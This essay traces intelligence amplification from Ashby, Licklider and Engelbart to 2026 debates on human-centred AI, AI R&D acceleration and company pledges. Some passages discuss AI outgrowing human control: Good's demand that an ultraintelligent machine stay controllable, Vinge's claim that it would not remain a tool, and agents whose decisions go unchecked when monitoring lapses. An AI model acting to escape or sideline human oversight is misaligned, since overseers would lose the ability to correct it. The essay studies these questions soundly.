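# Intelligence Amplification: Extending the Human Mind with Computers, or Being Displaced by Them

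## What intelligence amplification means and what human centrality means

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of computers, networks and interfaces to increase what a person or group can work out. The idea is almost as old as the computer; the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby was writing about it in 1956. People usually contrast IA with artificial intelligence, the project of building machines that think on their own. The two share most of their hardware and much of their software, but they differ in the role they give to humans. People have argued for decades about whether that role can last as machines improve.

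Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put the argument in the form that it still has. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. He saw four ways in which it could happen:

- Someone develops a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
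- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The interfaces between computers and people become so close that one may reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Any of these would bring on what Vinge called the Singularity, the point at which something smarter than people drives progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

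Vinge observed that most people who talk about superhuman intelligence have an AI project in mind. He called the contrasting approach Intelligence Amplification, meaning work on networks and human-computer interfaces. Every improvement in how people access and share information is, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, though the work looks mundane and most of its developers do not see it as a route to anything superhuman. Vinge thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

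He also thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. IA researchers only need to add to a working mind, while AI researchers must first find out what a mind is and then build all of it.

That reasoning has aged badly in one respect, because developers built today's AI systems without finding out what a mind is. The systems' abilities emerged from training large artificial neural networks, mostly on human writing. One could reply that this is also a way of building up from ourselves, since the raw material is human thought. But the resulting system includes no living person, and including one was the point of IA.

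The meaning of the term has changed slightly. In his notes for a later lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge listed IA and an internet that becomes alive and intelligent by itself as separate paths. His broader 1993 usage, which included networks, suits the dispute better, because people still have a part in the result when intelligence arises from a network and its users together.

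### One program, two uses

Vinge did not expect that programs could be sorted into IA and AI, because he thought advances in either field would often find applications in the other. Present-day usage supports his view.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 compared how people use its AI system, Claude, to produce blog posts and articles in different products (Anthropic, 2026). In the chat and Cowork products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent and carries out long tasks by itself, the median session had a single human prompt, though the requests were similar. The choice of model does not account for such differences. Across all kinds of work, when Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on its Sonnet model, Claude still had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to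 5.

The writer who goes through thirteen rounds of prompting presumably reads a draft, sees what is wrong with the argument, changes their mind about something and asks again. Vinge wanted something close to this when he complained that the decision-support programs of his day were too much like oracles and asked for more symmetrical ones, in which the user also guides the program. The writer who types one prompt is acting much like an editor who commissions an article.

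Counting rounds is only a rough guide, though. Anthropic sorts conversations into "augmentation", where the AI complements the user, and "automation", where the user hands over a task with little or no input. It puts some long exchanges under automation, such as when someone keeps asking for an email in a more casual tone. One person can go back and forth a dozen times without thinking about the content, while another can spend a morning working out what to ask, type it once, and study the answer closely. A use of a computer is IA if the person or group can work out something with it that they could not have worked out without it, and a log of prompts doesn't measure that directly.

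With this caution, the usage figures give an idea of the balance between augmentation and automation. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In the November data, automated use dominated where other companies' software calls Claude directly, Anthropic reported in January 2026. So people were using the same family of models in both ways on a very large scale.

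### Good's intelligence explosion

All sides in the dispute have to deal with an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made almost thirty years before Vinge's essay. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself has three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
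2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

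People designed the first machine, so if it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design a machine better than itself. Good (1962) had earlier imagined reaching this point in stages. One would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. One would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

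The weak place is the third step. The gains might shrink with each round, or each round might need more hardware and more experiments than the last, and nothing in the argument rules this out. Vinge allowed for one such outcome, in which hardware stops improving because nobody manages to automate the design work. Good was also wrong about the date, since he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. (His guess about its construction was better: he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry".)

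The closest thing to a test of the third step is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research inside one leading company. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several readings. The doubling could be the early part of Good's explosion or a large single gain from a very good tool, and a few more years of such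 measurements would make it much easier to tell which.

Good wrote about machines, but his second and third steps apply equally to any designer that outdoes unaided people, so a person joined to a computer could start the same process. This is why Vinge could say that network and interface research held something as profound as AI, and why he was drawn to IA, which "allows our participation". Whether Good's conclusion about human intelligence still holds when the designer is a person joined to a computer depends on what the person keeps contributing. People remain part of the explosion if they contribute something in every round, but if at some point they only slow the machine down, the explosion continues without them and IA will have been a stage on the way to AI.

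### Three meanings of human centrality

"Human centrality" can mean that humans are the most capable thinkers, that humans make the decisions, or that human well-being matters most. Humans could lose any one of these and keep the other two. They would lose the first if their intelligence fell far behind that of computers, but people who worry about the place of humans often have another loss in mind, or several at once.

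Machines might surpass people in every intellectual ability and still do as people tell them, for people's benefit. Vinge pictured this as a wonderful dream, "a willing slave, who has 1000 times your capabilities in every way". The idea is coherent, since heads of government decide every day on matters that their advisers understand better than they do. Good's docile machine is another example. He thought people would be wise to give up being the ablest as soon as possible, because their survival depended on it.

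Vinge did not believe that the arrangement would hold. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. But rabbits did not build humans or influence what humans would want, whereas people who build a machine have some influence over its goals. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much that influence is worth. Vinge's claim is also a prediction about what would happen after machines surpassed people in ability, since being surpassed does not by itself mean losing control.

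People can also stop making decisions while they are still the better judges. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read what their agents wrote. The employees still make decisions. They build tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement. But if employees neglected the monitoring, the agents' choices would stand wherever nobody had looked, even though an employee might be able to improve on any one of them. The work might still serve human purposes perfectly well, but people would no longer be making those decisions.

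Humans could remain the most capable and stay in charge while their good stopped counting most, even if no machine rebelled. They might choose this themselves. Vinge recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which was roughly "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Humans who took this seriously while they were still the most intelligent creatures might give the good of animals, or of simple artificial minds, the same weight as their own. Vinge also described an uglier possibility, taken from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Humans would still do the thinking and deciding, but the good of most humans would count for nothing. In all three definitions, "humans" can mean everybody or only a few, and a promise to keep humans in charge is worth much less to most people if it means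 only a few.

Vinge and Good both describe the reverse case, in which only the concern for human good survives. Vinge's best hope for people who stayed unaltered was "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being masters. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw people handing over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether the result was utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines then handled matters, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Six years later, his proviso was about keeping the machine under control. A machine could meet only one of these conditions, either by serving people well while ignoring their instructions or by obeying instructions that harmed them.

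### Where the positions part

Of the meanings of human centrality, being the most capable is the one most obviously under pressure in late 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, which he found with Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and their abilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse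 than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

There are four main positions on where this leaves human beings:

- Computers are tools for thought, which extend what a person can work out while the person goes on directing the work.
- Computer networks and their users together form a larger mind, in which people take part even though no single person runs it.
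- People can keep up by merging with machines through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it.
- Machines will displace humans whatever people do, and will take over the deciding along with the thinking.

Their supporters disagree about five questions, some of which are open to measurement:

- Does a person still add anything once the machine does better alone?
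- How much information can pass between a brain and a computer, and is that connection what holds people back?
- Do people who think with machines keep the skill and judgement that they would need to direct them?
- Is amplifying people safer than building separate machines? (Vinge had hoped so, and ended up unsure.)
- Would people who merged with machines still be themselves, which Vinge also doubted, and does it matter whether humans stay central in any of the three meanings?

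## The case for computers as tools that extend a person's thinking

Ashby, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart developed the idea of the computer as a tool for thought in texts from 1956 to 1962. Computers then filled rooms, and a scientist might wait a week for an answer, so the three were mostly describing machines that did not exist yet. They agreed that machines could make ordinary people much better at solving hard problems, but they had different ideas about what people would still do once the machines worked. Those differences matter more now that the machines have improved.

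### Intelligence as selection

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, began with the limits of the human brain. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so Ashby saw little hope in looking for a genius to sort out the world's economic problems. The Romans had been in the same position with physical work. They could look for exceptionally strong slaves, and perhaps they thought of breeding stronger ones, but the real advance came when engineers such as James Watt learned to use sources of power outside the body. By Ashby's figures, a workman of the 1950s had a thousand horsepower at his disposal and could produce about a tenth of one horsepower with his own muscles. The same ratio in thinking would give people an IQ of a million. (IQ scores rank people against each other, so the number has no clear meaning, but it gives an idea of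 how large a gain he had in mind.)

To amplify intelligence, Ashby needed a definition of it that an engineer could work with. He defined it as the power of appropriate selection, which means picking the right answer out of all the possible ones, because producing answers is easy. A child doodling mathematical symbols might happen to write cos²x + sin²x = 1. That equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, about 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this string of digits, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air also produces false equations, and the child is equally happy to write that the sum is 2. Someone who learns mathematics stops writing the false versions, and so becomes less productive and more selective.

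Ashby argued that a machine can be more intelligent than its designer. An old objection is that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, so it can do no more than the designer can. Ashby compared this to what a medieval engineer might have said about levers and pulleys: no machine worked by a man can give out more work than he puts in, so no machine can amplify his strength. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep every wheel in a factory turning. He lifts the coal, and then the coal burns and drives the engine. Neither stage creates energy, but the energy in the coal doesn't depend on the effort of lifting it, so a little work can release a lot.

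Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. Similarly, the directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the rest of the staff.

Ashby measured the gain in bits, where each bit is a choice that halves the number of possibilities. Suppose someone needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of 1 bit, because log₂ 2 = 1. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000 numbers, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Because the secretary looks up whichever plumber the caller chose, the caller's 1-bit choice determines the 15.6-bit selection.

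The directory example answers the objection because it shows that the amount of selection people put into a machine doesn't limit the amount that comes out. Looking up a name is easy, but the number of bits measures how many possibilities someone has ruled out, which has little to do with how hard it was to rule them out.

Ashby then described how a machine could do the selecting. He imagined two systems joined so that each affects the other. The pair can come to rest only in a state in which both parts are at rest, so each part has, as he put it, "a power of veto" over the resting states of the other. A designer could use this to solve a problem in the economy:

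1. The designer chooses a condition. Ashby's example was fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family.
2. The designer builds a solver that can rest only when it receives a signal that the condition holds, and connects it to the economy.
3. As long as the condition fails, the solver sends one random change after another into the economy.
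4. When some change brings the condition about, the solver comes to rest and the economy stays as it is.

The designer never needs to know which arrangement of the economy will work. Ashby had a small working model of the process, the Homeostat, in which four boxes of electrical components acted on one another in a complicated way. The machine had to keep four needles stable at their central positions. If a bystander reset the connections at random, it ran through combinations until the needles settled there again. Ashby had taken its about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which of them would help.

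Ashby proved only that if such a system settles, it settles in a state that meets the condition. Settling might take far too long. Suppose a problem has a thousand settings, with a hundred possible values for each. Trying every combination at one per second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long. If the solver could find the right value for each setting separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day. Ashby thought social and economic problems would often split this way, at least for a while, although he admitted nobody had explored the question properly.

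He also proposed shortening the search by running the trials on a model, which would spare a real economy the random changes, or by using continuity. When small changes in a design make only small changes in its performance, as in most aircraft design, a search can often move almost directly toward the best design. Developers of today's AI systems rely on this when they choose a measure of success and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers in small steps that gradually improve the score. The editors who later reprinted Ashby's article had already noticed that researchers in artificial intelligence were using his basic process all the time.

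This makes Ashby an odd forerunner of tools for thought. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) place him in a tradition that saw intelligence as arising from the interaction of people and machines, which they contrast with autonomous AI. But his 1956 amplifier involves hardly any interaction. Once the designer has connected the solver, the rest happens "so far as he is concerned, automatically". The designer gets a better economy but may not know why it is better.

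The person has to choose the condition, which is harder than it sounds because the solver stops at the first state that meets it, whatever else is true of that state. A government could bring unemployment below 100,000 by conscripting everyone who is out of work, and Ashby's three requirements don't rule that out. The designer would have to notice the problem, add a fourth requirement and start the machine again, probably more than once. In practice, people who want a good result have to keep going back to the machine, and computers in 1960 were very bad at that kind of exchange.

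### Getting ready to think

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, complained that a computer could only work on a problem that somebody had already formulated completely, and that it stopped if a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen. Many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and Licklider expected that people would solve them faster by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning as they went along. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who held that the difficulty lay in finding out what the question was. Licklider also wanted computers to be fast enough to help while events were still going on. In his example, a commander formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and next week receives a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers that suggest a tactic to simulate, but by then the battle is over.

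His main evidence for the value of such a partnership came from a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Plotting graphs took hours, and instructing an assistant how to plot took more, but when the graphs were ready he saw the relations immediately. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, he had to calculate for several hours, because no two of the experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. When the results were comparable, he learned what he needed in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it would take.

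Licklider had studied only his own working time, and he knew that the sample was inadequate, though he feared that he was typical. Taken at face value, the figure also limits how much a computer could speed him up. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, he would still have needed 15 per cent of the time to do the thinking at his old pace, which would have made him nearly seven times as fast. He might gain in other ways, such as by attempting problems that he would otherwise have avoided. But anyone who wanted a much larger increase in speed would eventually have to speed up the thinking itself.

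Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to what each did badly. In his account, people are flexible enough to change their plans when they learn something new, but they are slow and imprecise. Computers are fast and accurate but can carry out only a few elementary operations at a time, and only as programmed. So people would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, decide on criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations, which together are too common to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status" in these areas.

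He called the arrangement symbiosis, biologists' term for two different organisms living in close union. For example, a fig tree depends on one species of insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the tree's flowers, so each needs the other.

Licklider meant the comparison to exclude two other arrangements. In the first, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the direction and the machine extends an arm or an eye. Licklider thought that many recent systems had gone to the other extreme. Their designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left people to do the rest. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines", in which people "are there more to help than to be helped".

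A symbiosis and a humanly extended machine can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both a person might sit at a screen and deal with unusual cases. In the symbiosis, the designers gave the person this work because it is part of thinking a problem through, while in the humanly extended machine they would have automated it if they could. If someone later finds a way to automate the work, designers who were aiming at full automation will remove the person at once, but designers who wanted to help the person have a reason to look for something else that person could do.

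Licklider did not think that symbiosis would be the final form of complex technical systems. Herbert Gelernter's program for an IBM 704 computer was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the speed of high-school students in Brooklyn, and making similar mistakes. Licklider found it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what only brains could then do. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future.

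Before that, Licklider expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much militarily significant thinking on their own. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen years to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider added, but he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. One of the best-known arguments for computers as partners in thought was therefore about a period of uncertain length. He also expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they would do so later.

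### The person as part of a larger system

Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, had a more open-ended programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined its aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions. He had diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers in mind. He wanted to change how people worked all day, not to give them "isolated clever tricks".

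His example was an architect designing a building on a steep hillside. The architect works at a screen three feet wide, using a small keyboard and a pointer, with a computer as "clerk". The architect enters the thickness of a slab or the height of a wall and sees the structure take shape, then moves it five feet and looks at it from the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect strong sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It can also combine the daily movements of everyone who will use the building and mark where they would get in each other's way. At the end, the architect can hand over the whole design, with the lists and reasoning behind it, for a builder or client to explore and annotate.

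Ordinary design software now does much of this. In the example, the architect makes every important decision and understands the building better at each step.

Engelbart thought that people had never done their thinking with bare brains. A culture gives its members four kinds of help:

- artifacts, such as pencils, paper and computers
- language, which includes the concepts that people use to divide up the world as well as the symbols for them
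- methodology, meaning the procedures and strategies by which people organise their work
- training, which makes them skilful enough with the other three to get real use out of them

Engelbart called a person and their tools, language and methods an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Replacing one part can change how useful the others are. A new computer may do little for someone who keeps using old methods, and a new method may be useless until somebody builds the tool it requires.

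Engelbart's colleagues joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He rejected it at first because he wanted to match existing intelligence better to problems, not to make people more intelligent. He accepted it after asking where the intelligence in a complicated system is. Someone who takes apart an impressive computer program finds simpler instructions, then circuits, then transistors, and eventually physics that nobody fully understands, and none of these parts is intelligent. Engelbart concluded that intelligence comes from organising parts so that together they do more than the sum of what they do separately. He thought the same was true of nerve cells in a brain, and of a person with pencil and paper. By this reasoning, the whole H-LAM/T system has the amplified intelligence, while the person's native intelligence is unchanged.

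So what people can do with their minds today is probably not limited by their intelligence. Ashby had concluded from the empty right-hand end of the IQ distribution that people needed something outside themselves to do the selecting. Engelbart thought people had hardly begun to organise what they already had. He saw no reason why the gains should be smaller than those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

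A small invention could set off a large part of this gain. Engelbart asked his readers to imagine a typewriter with a pen-like reading device. When a writer sweeps the device over a line of an old draft, the machine types that line into the new one. At first this only saves typing. But it also makes it practical to write down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, so people can keep track of more complicated trains of thought. They might then keep better files, because the files are easy to reuse, and invent ways of working that depend on them. A change in a low-level skill spreads to the higher-level skills that use it, and the new high-level skills draw on abilities that had gone unused.

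To see how far such effects might go, Engelbart ran the experiment backwards and made a tool worse. He tied a pencil to a brick and had someone copy out a sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives these times:

| How the sentence was written | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
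| Pencil tied to a brick, writing large | 42 seconds |

The brick made writing more than three times slower. Writing large was quicker but used more paper, and an untrained hand was tired after copying the passage twice. Engelbart asked what civilisation would be like if the handiest writing tool had always been as heavy as a brick. Governments and merchants would have kept far fewer records. People would have done fewer calculations and written down fewer long arguments, and many might never have tried to work out difficult ideas.

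This experiment is very slight and measures only how long it takes to copy one sentence. Engelbart used it to support a hypothesis that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their ability to think, though he claimed it gave only a little intuitive support. Still, forty-five extra seconds hardly matter for one sentence, but over a long book the added time would probably determine whether anyone writes it. The same is true of any other step that a tool makes a few times easier.

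Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, warned readers not to take the framework as a detailed prediction, because a small modification could change its overall results. But he firmly recommended that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore wanted the first prototype to help people write computer programs. This was a plan for a self-reinforcing process with people taking part in every round, three years before Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion.

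In 1968, Engelbart demonstrated a working system in a 90-minute live video presentation at a computer conference in San Francisco. Charles Irby, who attended without knowing what to expect, says in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he was "completely blown away."

### Human-centred AI and the companies' promises

Human-centred AI, a movement among researchers who design how people and computers work together, is the closest thing today to Engelbart's programme. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, summarises its aim as AI that augments and empowers people and does not harm or replace them. Xu compares the present with the 1980s, when developers were building personal computers mainly for experts and designers had to insist on the needs of everyone else. Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, comes closer to Engelbart's theory by treating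 intelligence as a property of people and machines together, and prefers the term "extended intelligence".

Supporters of human-centred AI disagree about whether an AI system should be a tool or a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and other critics of the teammate idea fear that people who treat a system as a colleague will lose control of it. Xu thinks a system can be both a tool and a possible collaborator, as long as humans keep the leading role and final authority.

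Xu supports this condition with a prediction that AI alone will be unable to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations for the foreseeable future, and with a rule that humans must keep the final decision. The prediction looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did in January, when Xu made it, because systems now carry out long pieces of work after a single instruction. The rule doesn't depend on the prediction. A country can require that only a human judge may send someone to prison, and it can keep this law even if software becomes better at judging. But people who accept the rule only because they believe the prediction may abandon the rule if they stop believing the prediction.

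Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, object instead that human-centred AI treats people as users and leaves open who controls the technology and for whose benefit. They want to revive participatory design, which Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s when computers threatened skilled jobs. Workers had a say in how their employers introduced the machines, and researchers came to treat computers as a resource under skilled workers' control. The group wants the same for AI in schools, farms and factories. They admit that no local group can take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, so they concentrate on systems that others build on top of these models. A school could then shape its own AI teaching assistant, but a distant company would still decide how the underlying model behaves. This limits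 what participation can achieve, though teachers would probably still notice the difference made by shaping the assistant themselves.

The companies that train those models now describe their work much as Engelbart did. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), by Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, promised that AI would give people "more capability and agency". In May he wrote on X that the company wanted to "augment and elevate" people and did not want to build "entities to replace them", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compared AI with the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, where electric pumps and refrigerators took over some of the hardest housework. In August Altman told an interviewer that "the right approach is for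 people to deeply control the future", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported.

These statements of intent come from a company with products to sell and a worried public to reassure, and they have changed quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Eight months later Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were speaking of a "tandem" between humans and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The change may well be sincere, but OpenAI could return to its earlier goal just as it dropped it.

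Makers' intentions also don't determine how customers will use a product. According to Neowin, developers at King, the company behind Candy Crush, built internal AI tools to produce game levels faster, and King laid them off when they had finished. The tools displaced the people who made them, though they may have amplified the employees who stayed.

The comparison with electricity, which repeats Ashby's comparison with steam power, has a similar gap. It works well for pumps and refrigerators, because nobody wanted to keep hauling water. But electricity takes over effort and leaves the household to decide what to do with it, while an AI system can also take over some of the deciding.

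### A stable arrangement or a stage

Altman's own forecasts fit Licklider's idea of a temporary partnership better than a permanent one. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that the cognitive capacity inside data centres might exceed all human capacity outside them by late 2028. He also predicted that presidents, chief executives and leading scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI.

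Engelbart could have answered that dependence of this kind is nothing new. No chief executive today could run a large company without writing, but people still regard the executive as the one running it. If the intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, we should expect the person to be helpless without the rest of it. So depending on something doesn't by itself show that it is no longer a tool.

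The work left to the person matters more. In Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, Altman said he had underestimated how uneven the models' abilities would be. He said they do some things extremely well but are bad at supervising long and complex tasks, so people are still needed for judgement and coordination. This is good news for workers. But if people supervise only because the machines do it badly, they are doing the part that nobody has managed to automate, in what Licklider called a "humanly extended machine".

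Licklider's own division of labour has the same weakness, because it rests on a list of what computers could not do in 1960. Computers now do much more in pattern recognition than the secondary role he gave them, and they help to prove famous theorems. Some of the list has lasted longer. One sign is METR's poor opinion of evaluations designed by AI, since designing a good test is close to what Licklider meant by finding the question. But anyone who defends the human role by pointing to what machines still do badly has to revise the defence whenever machines improve.

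Ashby's account seems to leave people a role that no improvement in machines can remove, because somebody has to choose the condition that a solution must meet. A machine could propose conditions too, but a person would still have chosen the aim those proposals serve. However much of this work machines take over, a person makes the highest-level choice, even if it is only between two plans.

But a person can make such a choice without understanding the options. The caller who picks Green over Brown presumably knows something about the two plumbers. A minister who has to pick one of two economic plans, and cannot follow the reasoning behind either, also makes a 1-bit selection. That bit fixes a huge number of further choices, just as Ashby described, but the minister might as well have tossed a coin. People can therefore still formally make the decisions long after they have lost any real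 influence on what happens. How much they direct depends on how well they understand the options, which counting bits cannot measure.

Engelbart's requirement deals with this better. He assumed that the key decision in solving a problem would come from the state of the person's mind at that moment, so the whole system had to develop the person's understanding until he or she could make that decision. By this standard, a computer that gives a correct answer has done only part of the job. The standard can also still apply as machines improve, at least in principle. A system that can find a proof no human could find might also be very good at explaining it, and people could go on understanding far more than they ever would alone, even if they no longer made the discoveries.

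Engelbart's framework does not guarantee this, however. He distinguished processes that a person carries out alone, processes that an artifact carries out alone, and mixtures of the two. He also described an "executive" capability, which plans the work and decides which step comes next, and he assumed that a person would supply most of it. An AI agent that carries out a long task after one instruction now supplies much of it. Since the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, the system can become more intelligent while the person in it does and understands less, and this would still look like a success when measured from outside.

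Understanding a plan also takes time, so a company that waits for its managers to understand one will usually be slower than a competitor that doesn't wait. If the plans are mostly good, the competitor will usually avoid any harm from skipping this step. The wait improves the result only if the person still adds something, which researchers can measure. Companies have their own reasons to keep people in the work if those people add a lot, and in that case Licklider's interim continues. If people add little or nothing, they will stay in the work only where laws, professional rules or personal preferences keep them there, and where others accept that some things will take longer and cost more.

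## The case that computer networks and their users form a larger mind

Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart mostly wrote about one person working with one machine. Other writers expected more from connecting people to each other, and some called the result a mind. If they are right, it may matter less that a minister cannot follow an economic plan alone, because a group that includes the minister could understand it.

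### From a world encyclopaedia to a global brain

The novelist H. G. Wells proposed a Permanent World Encyclopaedia in his essay *World Brain* (1937). A large staff would keep an index of all human knowledge up to date, and students anywhere could project a microfilm of the rarest book onto a screen. Places as far apart as Peru, China and Iceland would hold complete copies of the encyclopaedia, so that no single disaster could destroy it. Wells called this a "planetary memory" and an "all-human cerebrum".

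In the preface to a book of the same name, Wells (1938) went further and asked for "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself", which he hoped would direct human affairs better than dictators or "do-nothing" democracies. But a memory is far from a directing intelligence. The weak part of his plan has turned out to be the assumption that shared knowledge would give people a shared purpose. People still disagree about what to do, even though anyone with an internet connection can now consult something close to his encyclopaedia.

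Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War, was more interested in how people find their way through such a store. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that an index files each item in one place, while the mind jumps from one thought to another by association. He imagined the memex, a desk with screens, a keyboard and a microfilm library inside. Its essential feature let the owner display two items side by side and join them by tapping a key, then later call up either one from the other.

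The memex was a private machine, but its owner could pass on his reasoning by sharing trails of linked documents. In Bush's example, the owner wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopaedia article to a passage in a history book, then adds textbooks on elasticity and a page of his own analysis. Years later, when a friend mentions how stubbornly people resist inventions, the owner gives him a copy of the whole trail, which the friend puts into his own memex. Bush expected "trail blazers" to build trails professionally, so that a master's students would inherit the steps of his reasoning as well as his results.

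Licklider became interested in networks partly because of cost. A large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive for one user, so he imagined "thinking centers" that many people would share, with fast lines between them. Eight years later he and Robert Taylor, who was funding computer research at the Pentagon, wrote *The Computer as a Communication Device*, which is reprinted in Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990). They defined communication as "cooperative modeling". Each person at a meeting has a mental model of the project that nobody else can inspect, and it tends to reflect what that person hopes. People communicate when they make their models agree to some extent, and this is much easier if everyone can see and change a model outside their heads.

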